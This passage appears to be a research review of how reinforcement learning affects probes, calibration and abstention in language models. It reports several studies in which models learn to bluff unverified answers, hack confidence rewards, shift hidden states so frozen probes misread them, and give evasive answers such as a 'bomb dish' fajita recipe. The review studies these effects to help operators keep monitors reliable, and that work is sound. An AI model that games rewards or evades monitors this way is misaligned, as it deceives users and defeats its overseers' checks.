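Refitting a probe on a post-trained model should not require more labels than fitting one on its base model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that probes that predict whether a statement is true made fewer errors on post-trained versions of OLMo 3 than on the base model, whatever the number of labels.

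A probe usually has to be retrained for a different family of models, because the hidden states may not even have the same length. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tried to avoid this by using unlabelled text to map probes between families. Probes built from the difference between class averages transferred best, matching or beating logistic regression. Even if a transferred probe ranks the new model's answers well, the operator still has to label some of them to set a threshold.

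## When training rewards answers and leaves the signal alone

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. In a common method called GRPO, the model samples several answers to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence or hidden states. Training can still change both, so it can also change any abstention score computed from them.

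### Why guessing pays

Under that reward, "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average. Most benchmarks grade the same way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit.

Such grading also affects which models and methods developers choose. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate on SimpleQA than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini gets over three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. Kalai and colleagues also had four frontier models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed.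 This reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

One proposal is to state the penalty for errors in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. This is Chow's rule written as an exam instruction. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, models followed such instructions only loosely, so they may need training to follow them well.

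### Confidence after training on correctness

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics and tested it on competition problems. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts calibration error only where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

In one proof, this kind of training ends with all of the probability on a single response. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns the same reward. Still, the reward gives the model no reason to stay uncertain.

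In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Some of the passages were missing, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Training on correctness raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. The table compares several confidence scores on HotpotQA and six other question sets. ECE is expected calibration error.

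| Model and score | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Trained on correctness, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Trained on correctness, probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Trained on correctness, linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
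| Trained on correctness, separate classifier model | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Trained with a calibration reward, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Training on correctness seems to have improved calibration on HotpotQA (the first two rows) only by raising accuracy. A model that always stated 100% confidence and was right 63% of the time would have an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, exactly the figures in the second row. On the other question sets, where accuracy barely changed, calibration got worse.

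On HotpotQA, the token probabilities rank answers best but are far too high, so an operator could use them only with a threshold set on labelled answers. The probe's scores are close to the model's accuracy on average but barely separate right answers from wrong ones. When Damani and colleagues trained the model on mathematics instead, the probe ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.65 against 0.52 for the token probabilities. An operator therefore has to compare signals again on the trained model. The probe read only the last layer, so a probe on another layer might have done better.

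### Paying for calibrated confidence

The last row of the table comes from a reward that also scores the model's stated confidence. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

reward = c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Stating a confidence of 0.70 earns an average reward of 0.49, while stating 1.00 earns 0.40. When the stated confidence matches the probability p that the answer is right, the average reward is p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

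The first term is essential. With the Brier term alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state zero confidence and lose nothing, while an honest 70% answer would lose 0.21 on average. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome also fails, even with the first term in place. A calibrated answer then earns

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is negative when p is below about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so it would pay better than an honest attempt at a hard question.

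Damani and colleagues found that the calibration reward reduced accuracy only slightly on HotpotQA (62.1% against 63.0%). Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, since prompting the model trained only on correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar questions, the model trained with the calibration reward still had an ECE of 0.21, so a confidence of 0.90 on such questions can't be read as a 90% chance of being correct.

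Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy on competition mathematics. They argue that when a model is overconfident but its more confident answers are more often right, the update that improves accuracy partly opposes the one that improves calibration. Their method rewards the reasoning tokens only for correctness and the stated-confidence tokens only for calibration. Across five mathematics benchmarks, it matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO and reduced ECE from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

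Other researchers have varied the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration. It also describes rewards that favour overconfidence or underconfidence, which tended to produce the expected bias in its experiments.

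### When a bluff pays more than an attempt

Training can also reward claims that nobody has checked. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give the example of a model that has to say whether a short program is correct. The program should find a term of an arithmetic sequence, but it contains n − 2 where it needs n − 1. The model can call the program buggy and give an input on which it fails, which a checker can confirm by running it. The model can also call the program correct, but tests can't prove this, so training that relies on them also rewards this verdict when they miss a bug.

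Their main experiments use logic puzzles with the same structure. Each puzzle gives facts, rules and a goal, and asks whether the goal can be derived. On a puzzle whose goal is underivable, the model has two options:

- a bluff, in which it says "derivable" without a valid proof and always receives b;
- an attempt, in which it says "underivable" and lists everything that can be derived, and receives r if the checker accepts the list and 0 otherwise.

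If the checker accepts a share p of the attempts, an attempt earns pr on average. GRPO compares each answer's reward with its group's average, so in a group with both attempts and bluffs, training reinforces attempts when pr > b. Suppose p = 0.77 and b = 0.60. With r = 0.831, an attempt earns 0.64 on average. In a group of four attempts and four bluffs, the average is then 0.62, so attempts are 0.02 above it and bluffs 0.02 below. With r = 0.621, an attempt earns 0.48 on average, and training reinforces bluffs.

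However, the success rate p can rise during training. To measure the effect, Bottman and Oblomkov also ran a lottery, which rewarded each attempt with probability equal to the starting model's success rate, whether or not the attempt was valid. These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter model on the easier puzzles, with proofs two levels deep. Honesty is the share of underivable puzzles that the model calls underivable.

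| pr/b at the start | Final honesty with the checker | Final honesty with the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% in both seeds | 0% |
| 0.93 | 35% and 76% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 68% to 85% in four seeds | 0% to 1% in four seeds |
| 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

When pr/b started at 0.95, bluffs earned more reward at first and honesty fell. Because the checker rewarded only valid attempts, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.86. This raised pr/b to 1.06, and honesty recovered. Under the lottery, the model had no reason to improve its attempts, and they disappeared. The race in the title is whether attempts improve before bluffs replace them. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that started with pr/b above 1 collapsed.

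Puzzles with derivable goals complicate the comparison. "Derivable" is the right answer there, and training on those puzzles makes the model more likely to give it everywhere. To a first approximation, honesty rises at a given step only if

pr/b > 1 + κ

where p is averaged over the puzzles on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ measures the pull from puzzles with derivable goals. This pull fades once the model answers those puzzles consistently, so honesty in runs just above 1 first dipped and then recovered.

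Too large a reward for attempts causes the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, a code model labeled only 45% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% before training. A better schedule starts with a moderately high reward and lowers it once the model's attempts have improved. On harder puzzles, with proofs three levels deep, a model first trained only on valid answers ended 78% to 82% honest. At the same ratio, the model without that first stage ended 20% to 47% honest.

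### The same comparison for "I don't know"

Bottman and Oblomkov also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty λ for a wrong one. Adding λ to every payoff doesn't change the comparison, so abstaining is a sure payment of b = λ and a right answer earns r = 1 + λ. The condition pr/b > 1 becomes

λ < p/(1 − p)

Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so answering and abstaining would earn the same average reward at a wrong-answer penalty of 2.34. With penalties below this threshold, the trained model abstained on only 1% to 3% of the test problems. At 1.25 times the threshold, it still answered 94% of them, because training had raised its accuracy above the 75% needed for answering to earn more than abstaining. At four times the threshold, answering required 90% accuracy, which the model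 didn't reach, and it abstained on at least 99% of the problems, including every one it had solved in all eight samples before training.

Under Chow's rule, the model would answer those problems, but the reward mostly changed how often it abstained across all problems together. A threshold on an external or internal score could have kept the reliable answers. Milder rewards can work better. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

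### A probe fitted before the collapse

When a model bluffs, its hidden states may still distinguish derivable puzzles from underivable ones. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a logistic regression probe on the hidden state at the last token of each puzzle. A positive score meant derivable and a negative score meant underivable, and the probe was 99% accurate on the easier puzzles. They then applied the probe, without refitting it, to the ten models whose honesty had collapsed on those puzzles.

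The probe still separated derivable from underivable puzzles well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But underivable puzzles, which should score below zero, now averaged between +2 and +13, depending on the model, while derivable ones averaged between +22 and +27. With the original cutoff of zero, the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable.

These invented scores show how both results can hold:

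| Puzzle | Truth | Score before | Score after | Reading after, cutoff at 0 | Reading after, cutoff at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | underivable | −14 | +4 | derivable | underivable |
| B | underivable | −9 | +11 | derivable | underivable |
| C | derivable | +21 | +22 | derivable | derivable |
| D | derivable | +25 | +27 | derivable | derivable |

Both derivable puzzles score higher than both underivable ones before and after training, so AUROC is 1 both times. The old cutoff now misclassifies half of the puzzles, while a cutoff of 16 classifies them all correctly. Frozen thresholds also failed after ordinary model updates, but here the scores moved towards the model's false answer, which is particularly harmful.

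The probe classifies a puzzle as derivable or underivable, and an operator can check the model's answer against that result. If the model answers "derivable" and the probe gives "underivable", the answer is probably wrong. The collapsed models answered "derivable" almost every time. On puzzle A, the old cutoff also gives "derivable", so the system shows a wrong answer.

Suppose half of the puzzles are underivable and the system shows an answer only when the probe agrees with it. At the published error rates, it would show nearly all of the right answers and 55% to 98% of the wrong ones. Selective risk would be about 35% to 49%, compared with 50% if the system showed every answer.

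As with the guardrail probes, the labels don't depend on the model, so the operator can choose a new cutoff by running stored puzzles through the trained model. Refitting the probe on the collapsed models also worked, with 97.5% to 98.8% accuracy.

On the harder puzzles, the probe was only 90% accurate before training, and its AUROC in the collapsed models was 0.90 to 0.95. Bottman and Oblomkov tested only linear probes at one token position, in one 3-billion-parameter model trained on synthetic puzzles. They did not test a probe trained to predict whether the model's own answer was right, which may behave differently because training changes the answers. They cite Nabi, who found that refitted probes stayed accurate after GRPO but that their direction had rotated. A frozen probe could then rank inputs less accurately, in addition to needing a new cutoff.

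## When the signal itself becomes a training target

A probe can score answers that no program can check, so a developer may want to reward a model for high-scoring answers. The average score will then rise, either because the model gives more right answers or because its wrong answers score higher. By Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimize for it. The cutoff for Bottman and Oblomkov's probe failed even though training never rewarded high probe scores, and a direct reward would optimize for them more strongly.

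### Higher coverage with more errors

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and the system shows only the answers that pass a score threshold, which are 480 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Training on the score could leave accuracy at 60% but let more right and wrong answers pass. It could also raise accuracy to 75% without changing the share of right answers or the share of wrong answers that pass.

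| | Accuracy | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 80% | 5% | 50% | 4% |
| After, answers score higher | 60% | 90% | 20% | 62% | 13% |
| After, more answers are right | 75% | 80% | 5% | 61% | 2% |

Coverage rises by almost the same amount in both cases, so an operator who looks only at coverage could not tell them apart. If the operator had certified a selective risk of at most 5%, the system would still meet that limit in the last row but exceed it by 8 percentage points in the middle row. The operator would get little warning from AUROC, which falls only from 0.88 to 0.85 in the middle row when it is computed just from whether each answer passes.

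Selecting the highest-scoring of several samples applies the same pressure more mildly, because it favours high scores but doesn't change the model. Suppose the model before training gives the same answer to a question every time, but the score varies independently between samples. Keeping the highest-scoring of four samples raises a wrong answer's chance of passing from 5% to 19%, and selective risk from 4% to 11%. With 16 samples, these figures reach 56% and 27%. In practice, repeated samples of the same answer tend to have similar scores, which weakens the effect. Selection can also help when only some of the samples are right. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) treats training, selection and prompt revision as three routes to the same failure, and argues that reliable improvement requires evidence of quality that doesn't depend on the score.

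A badly designed reward can make answers worse. The Brier-only reward described earlier, for example, favours deliberate errors, a problem that *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* calls confidence reward hacking. The paper reports that such hacking can arise selectively on practical datasets, and that rewards designed to prevent it are resistant.

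### Where the score comes from

The average score is the sum, over all possible answers y, of each answer's probability π(y) times its score s(y). A small training step changes it by approximately

Σ Δπ(y) × s(y) + Σ π(y) × Δs(y)

The left sum comes from giving high-scoring answers more often, and the right sum from giving higher scores to the same answers. Suppose a model gives a correct answer with a score of 0.9 on 60% of attempts and a wrong one with a score of 0.3 on the other 40%, for an average of 0.66. Giving the correct answer on 80% of attempts raises the average to 0.78. So does raising the wrong answer's score to 0.6 without changing how often the model gives each answer.

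Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate these two effects in the training gradient, which tells the developer how to adjust the model's weights. The design determines which effects training can exploit:

- If a frozen copy of the model reads the text and supplies the hidden states, the same text always gets the same score. The model can raise its reward only by writing different text, although it may find text that the copy overrates.
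- If the probe reads the hidden states of the model in training, but the training method treats the score as a fixed number, nothing pushes directly on the score of a given text. That score can still move as the weights change.
- If the gradient passes through the score, training pushes directly on the hidden states that the probe reads.

Fel and colleagues compared the last two designs while training models to avoid reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task as intended. When the gradient passed through the score, hacking declined, but the original probe became much less accurate. The original probe stayed largely reliable when the gradient was blocked. A refitted linear probe recovered the signal.

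*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tested frozen monitors whose scores had shaped the reward. It replayed 553 labelled responses, about half of them reward hacking, through the trained models. The monitors still flagged nearly all the hacking responses, with few false alarms. Because these were stored responses, the test doesn't show whether the monitors would catch new kinds of hacking that the trained models might produce.

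### Probes as rewards for factual answers

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), the study closest to abstention, used a frozen copy of Gemma 3 12B to make the model hallucinate less. Gemma wrote long answers to about 20,000 factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model, then used web search to check about five million claims in those answers and found 23% of them unsupported.

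Prasad and colleagues trained probes on these labels. Two of the probes locate claims in an answer and estimate the chance that each is false. When the estimate reaches 0.7, the model has to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two other probes estimate whether the retraction or correction succeeded, and their estimates form the main part of the reward. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for grading with Gemini.

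The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of this, 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims and 13 from it retracting or correcting ones it had made. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Using the same monitoring and inserted corrections with the untrained model reduced hallucinations by about 31%, so roughly half of the improvement didn't require training against the probes.

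The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't reduce its errors by claiming less. Selecting among more samples from the untrained model, up to 256, kept increasing the share of successful corrections and retractions, according to Gemini's grades. But Gemini had also labeled the probes' training data, so a mistake that Gemini makes consistently could raise both the reward and the measured success. Prasad and colleagues checked labels by hand to reduce this risk.

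The reward probes were also tested on the trained model's own hidden states, in one training run. For each flagged claim, the model wrote 32 responses, and the probes chose the best. Success rates were almost the same whether the probes read the frozen copy or the trained model. The probes could therefore still rank responses about as well after training, but the test doesn't measure their calibration.

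Prasad and colleagues showed that their probes were calibrated before training but don't report calibration afterwards. They do report results at a threshold of 0.7 for the probes that flag false claims, which were never used for the reward. When the trained model ran without inserted corrections, 88% of the flagged claims were false, and the probes flagged 61% of all false claims. If 21% of the trained model's claims are false, which is 10% below the original rate, withholding the flagged claims would give a coverage of about 86% and a selective risk of about 9%. Because these results cover only one threshold, they don't show whether an estimate of 0.9 still means a 90% chance of error.

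The paper concludes that the intended behaviour was easier for Gemma to learn than evading the probes, but it leaves open whether this would hold with more optimization.

### A calibrated judge

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured the calibration of a score while it served as the reward. The score is a separate 27-billion-parameter judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, froze it, and used its estimates to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems.

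The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% it reached when trained with the answer key. With random rewards it reached only 72.8%. Across the 25,600 answers the model wrote during training, the judge's estimates had an AUROC of 0.956 and an expected calibration error of 0.074. The estimates averaged 4 to 6 points below the model's true accuracy throughout training, and there was no sign that the model was learning to exploit the judge.

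In another run, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the starting model usually got wrong. The judge still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89, but its estimates averaged 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were right. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 65% of the right answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones. An abstention rule with that threshold would have a selective risk of about 42%.

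The judge accepted about the same share of wrong answers throughout training, so the overconfidence seems to come from the harder questions, not from the reward. An operator who saw only the final calibration error couldn't distinguish these causes. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

### Preference training and a direct penalty

Both of these projects trained the model without passing gradients through the score. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared a similar setup with one that does pass gradients through the score. They trained Gemma 3 1B to reply less offensively to toxic internet comments.

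For preference training, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. A probe picked the least and most toxic replies from each set of five, and training then made the model favour the less toxic one. The probe scored the replies before training began, so later changes in the model's hidden states couldn't affect those choices.

For supervised training, the model learned to predict toxic comments while a penalty discouraged hidden states that the probe read as toxic:

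loss = prediction loss + λ × the probe's estimated probability of toxicity

Here the gradient passes through the frozen probe. The model can lower the penalty by moving its hidden states, whatever text it later writes.

Before training, 22% to 23% of the model's replies were toxic. The table shows the results after training. The unused probes were trained on other data and were not used to train the model.

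| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, unused probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
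| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Wehner and Fritz conclude that preference training preserves the signal, while supervised training lets the model partly evade the probe. The evidence for evasion is weak, because AUROC fell only from 0.974 to 0.942 in a single run, and refitting the probe restored it. The penalty also had little effect on behaviour, since the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies out of 100. Stronger training pressure might degrade the signal more.

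Training with the text classifier produced the least toxic model, but probes were worst at detecting toxicity in that model, even though its training never used a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's preferences pushes the model to keep the features that the probe reads. Chance may also explain part of the difference, because so few toxic replies were left. Either way, leaving a probe out of training doesn't guarantee that it will keep working.

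They think the supervised penalty mostly lowered the scores of toxic and harmless replies together, so a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. If correctness scores were the training target, they would rise instead, and the system would need a higher threshold.

### Frozen, updated and retrained probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) applied much stronger pressure, using probes as the only signal for changing the model's behaviour. In the main experiments, it trained two models that comply with harmful requests to produce less harmful text. For each token the model wrote, the penalty with a single probe was

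max(0, 1 + z)

where z is the probe's score and a positive score means harmful. A token with a score of 2 costs 3, and one with a score of −1 or lower costs nothing. The gradient passed through the score. A separate penalty kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

The experiments compared three ways of handling the probe. A frozen probe stayed the same throughout. An updated probe was trained further after every training step, on the same labelled texts but with the model's current hidden states. A retrained probe started from scratch after each step.

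With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero, but the models stayed harmful, scoring above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The probe's scores for harmful and harmless texts had moved down together until both fell on the harmless side of its threshold. The probe could still rank harmful texts above harmless ones, but its threshold no longer separated them. If a correctness score shifted in the same way, coverage would approach 100% and selective risk would approach the model's ordinary error rate, while AUROC would barely change.

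Updated and retrained probes made the models much less harmful. The probes' directions rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training, so the final probes had little in common with the original ones. In a separate experiment, one updated linear probe raised Qwen3-14B's score on an honesty test from 0.47 to 0.63, and a set of them raised it to 0.75.

In all three regimes, newly fitted linear probes could still separate harmful from harmless text after the models were trained against a single linear probe. Their AUROC was 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. These tests used existing texts with fixed labels, whereas a correctness probe would need newly graded answers.

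The models also learned unintended ways to lower the harmfulness score. They almost never refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas and called it a "bomb dish", and other responses were garbled. A model trained to raise a correctness score could similarly learn to give vague or trivial answers, which are rarely wrong but unhelpful. Selective risk and coverage would not reveal this, so an operator also has to check whether the answers are still useful.

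The paper describes frozen probes as easy to exploit, which seems to conflict with the success of *Features as Rewards*. But those probes read hidden states from the model being trained, so the gradient can change the states, whereas *Features as Rewards* also freezes the model that supplies them. When Fel and colleagues returned to the harmfulness task with a fixed direction on a frozen copy, their models were less harmful than those trained with updated probes, at the same level of general ability. The signal also remained easier to read in the trained models.

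### Moved and lost information

When a probe stops working, the information it used may have moved within the model or disappeared from the layer. Fel and colleagues propose a series of checks, each changing more of the original monitor than the last. An operator tries the original probe, then a refitted linear probe, a nonlinear probe on the same layer, a probe on another layer, and finally a separate model that reads the text.

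An experiment with an image model trained to tell land birds from water birds shows why a refitted linear probe isn't always enough. In the training images, the background always matched the type of bird, so the model could classify the birds from the background alone. To prevent this, the researchers applied LEACE, a method that removes linearly readable information, to the background signal at layer 9. At that layer, the original background probe then had an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe had 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still exceeded 0.98. Linear probes could detect the background again within two layers.

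Suppose, for example, that a hidden state has two entries. For right answers, the state is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) equally often, and for wrong answers it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1) equally often. Both groups average (0, 0), and every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. Yet the product of the two entries is 1 for every right answer and −1 for every wrong one.

Fel and colleagues also penalized the bird model's use of one fixed background direction, and the background information moved to another direction. Recomputing the direction every 100 steps kept the penalty on whichever direction carried the information. Some penalties on the last layer removed the information so thoroughly that a nonlinear probe couldn't recover it.

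| What happened | Original probe | Refitted linear probe | Nonlinear probe | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores shifted | Ranks well, wrong threshold | Works | Works | A new threshold |
| Information moved to another direction | Ranks poorly | Works | Works | A refitted probe and a new threshold |
| Information became nonlinear | Ranks poorly | Ranks poorly | Works | A nonlinear probe or another layer, and a new threshold |
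| Information left the layer | Ranks poorly | Ranks poorly | Ranks poorly | Another layer or an outside signal, and a new threshold |

### Training a model to stay readable

Developers can also train a model so that chosen information remains readable. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) starts with a score for written explanations of hidden states. One network turns a hidden state into text, and another tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that text. The explanation scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

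An explanation can have a high reconstruction score and still be false. In a published system's explanations of Qwen 2.5 7B, Dingeto changed specific claims to false ones. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims, though the test probably misses some claims that matter. In experiments on synthetic text, where the correct content was known, the two networks developed private codes in all five standard runs, meaning that the explanations contained false wording the second network had learned to rely on. Most of that reliance disappeared when Dingeto substituted an independently trained network. A decoded reasoning trace could also be readable but false if training rewarded it for reconstruction.

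Training the model to bring its hidden states closer to their reconstructions, an apparent remedy, caused representation collapse. A reconstruction leaves out some details, so pulling the hidden state towards it removes them from the model too. For example, if a hidden state is (3, 2), where the 3 represents a topic and the 2 a detail, and its reconstruction is (3, 0), training gradually shrinks the 2 towards 0. Linear probes lost accuracy even after they were refitted, which indicates that the information hadn't just moved to another direction. The model's ability to predict text didn't change, so ordinary performance measures didn't detect the collapse.

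Another remedy is to keep a fixed probe as a guide while the model continues training. Drift reduced the probes to near-chance performance within 1,500 steps, although the information was still in the model. Realignment with an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) restored the old probes' performance in all nine cases, while a rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. The threshold would still need checking, as in Shire and Kim's tests.

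Dingeto's own method, RECAP, trains small linear predictors together with the model:

loss = prediction loss + w × error of the added predictors

The added predictors are trained to match known facts about the text, such as whether a particular word appeared recently, rather than to produce high scores. If the labels marked answers as right or wrong, raising the score of a wrong answer would increase the loss. Alkiek and colleagues' fine-tuning, described earlier, applied this approach to correctness.

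In Pythia-160M, a small language model, RECAP made 64 chosen words easier to detect. Newly fitted probes had an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. Prediction loss rose by 0.010 nats, too small an increase to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats.

The added predictors' error could also be misleading. In the first attempt with 512 words, it fell during training, but new probes couldn't detect which words a passage contained. Most words are absent from most passages, so the predictors did well by always predicting "absent". If a word appears in 1% of passages, that prediction is right 99% of the time. Giving present and absent words equal weight fixed this. A developer who trains for readability therefore has to test it with a new probe, not with the predictors used in training.

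Readability also declined within a few hundred steps when fine-tuning continued without the added predictors. Occasional retraining maintained it with about a tenth of the compute of continuous training. The benefit didn't extend to words outside the chosen set. Changing the hidden state that held the chosen words barely affected the model's behaviour, so RECAP can show what the model stores without showing that the model uses it.

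### Checks after training

People can also deliberately push models to defeat readers of this kind, so a signal that works in ordinary training may still fail against an adversary. For less deliberate failures, an operator can use a second signal, fresh labels and a new certificate.

The second signal shouldn't contribute to the reward or help choose between versions of the model. Another probe on the same hidden states is a weak choice because training against some probes can also make others less accurate. When Wehner and Fritz added the penalty in their supervised toxicity experiment, AUROC fell by 0.010 to 0.014 for the unused probes and by 0.016 to 0.032 for the training probes. Agreement between sampled answers depends less on any one direction in the hidden states, though training can change it too. If coverage under the rewarded score rises from 50% to 62% while agreement stays the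 same, the operator has reason to investigate, but needs labels to tell which signal is right.

The labeled answers must be ones that the trained model wrote and the system accepted. In the example with 60% accuracy, selective risk rose from 4% to 13%. An operator who labels 100 randomly chosen accepted answers and investigates if eight or more are wrong would detect this rise about 95% of the time. If the risk were still 4%, the chance of a false alarm would be about 5%. People or a reliable checker should supply the labels, not the model that helped train the probe.

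The operator has to wait until training is over to certify the final threshold. They first fix the model, the probe and the number of samples per question, then certify the threshold on questions that played no part in those choices. Keeping the version with the highest average score out of ten trained versions also puts optimization pressure on the score, even if no version was trained on it. If the deployed system will choose the best of 32 answers, the calibration answers must be chosen the same way.
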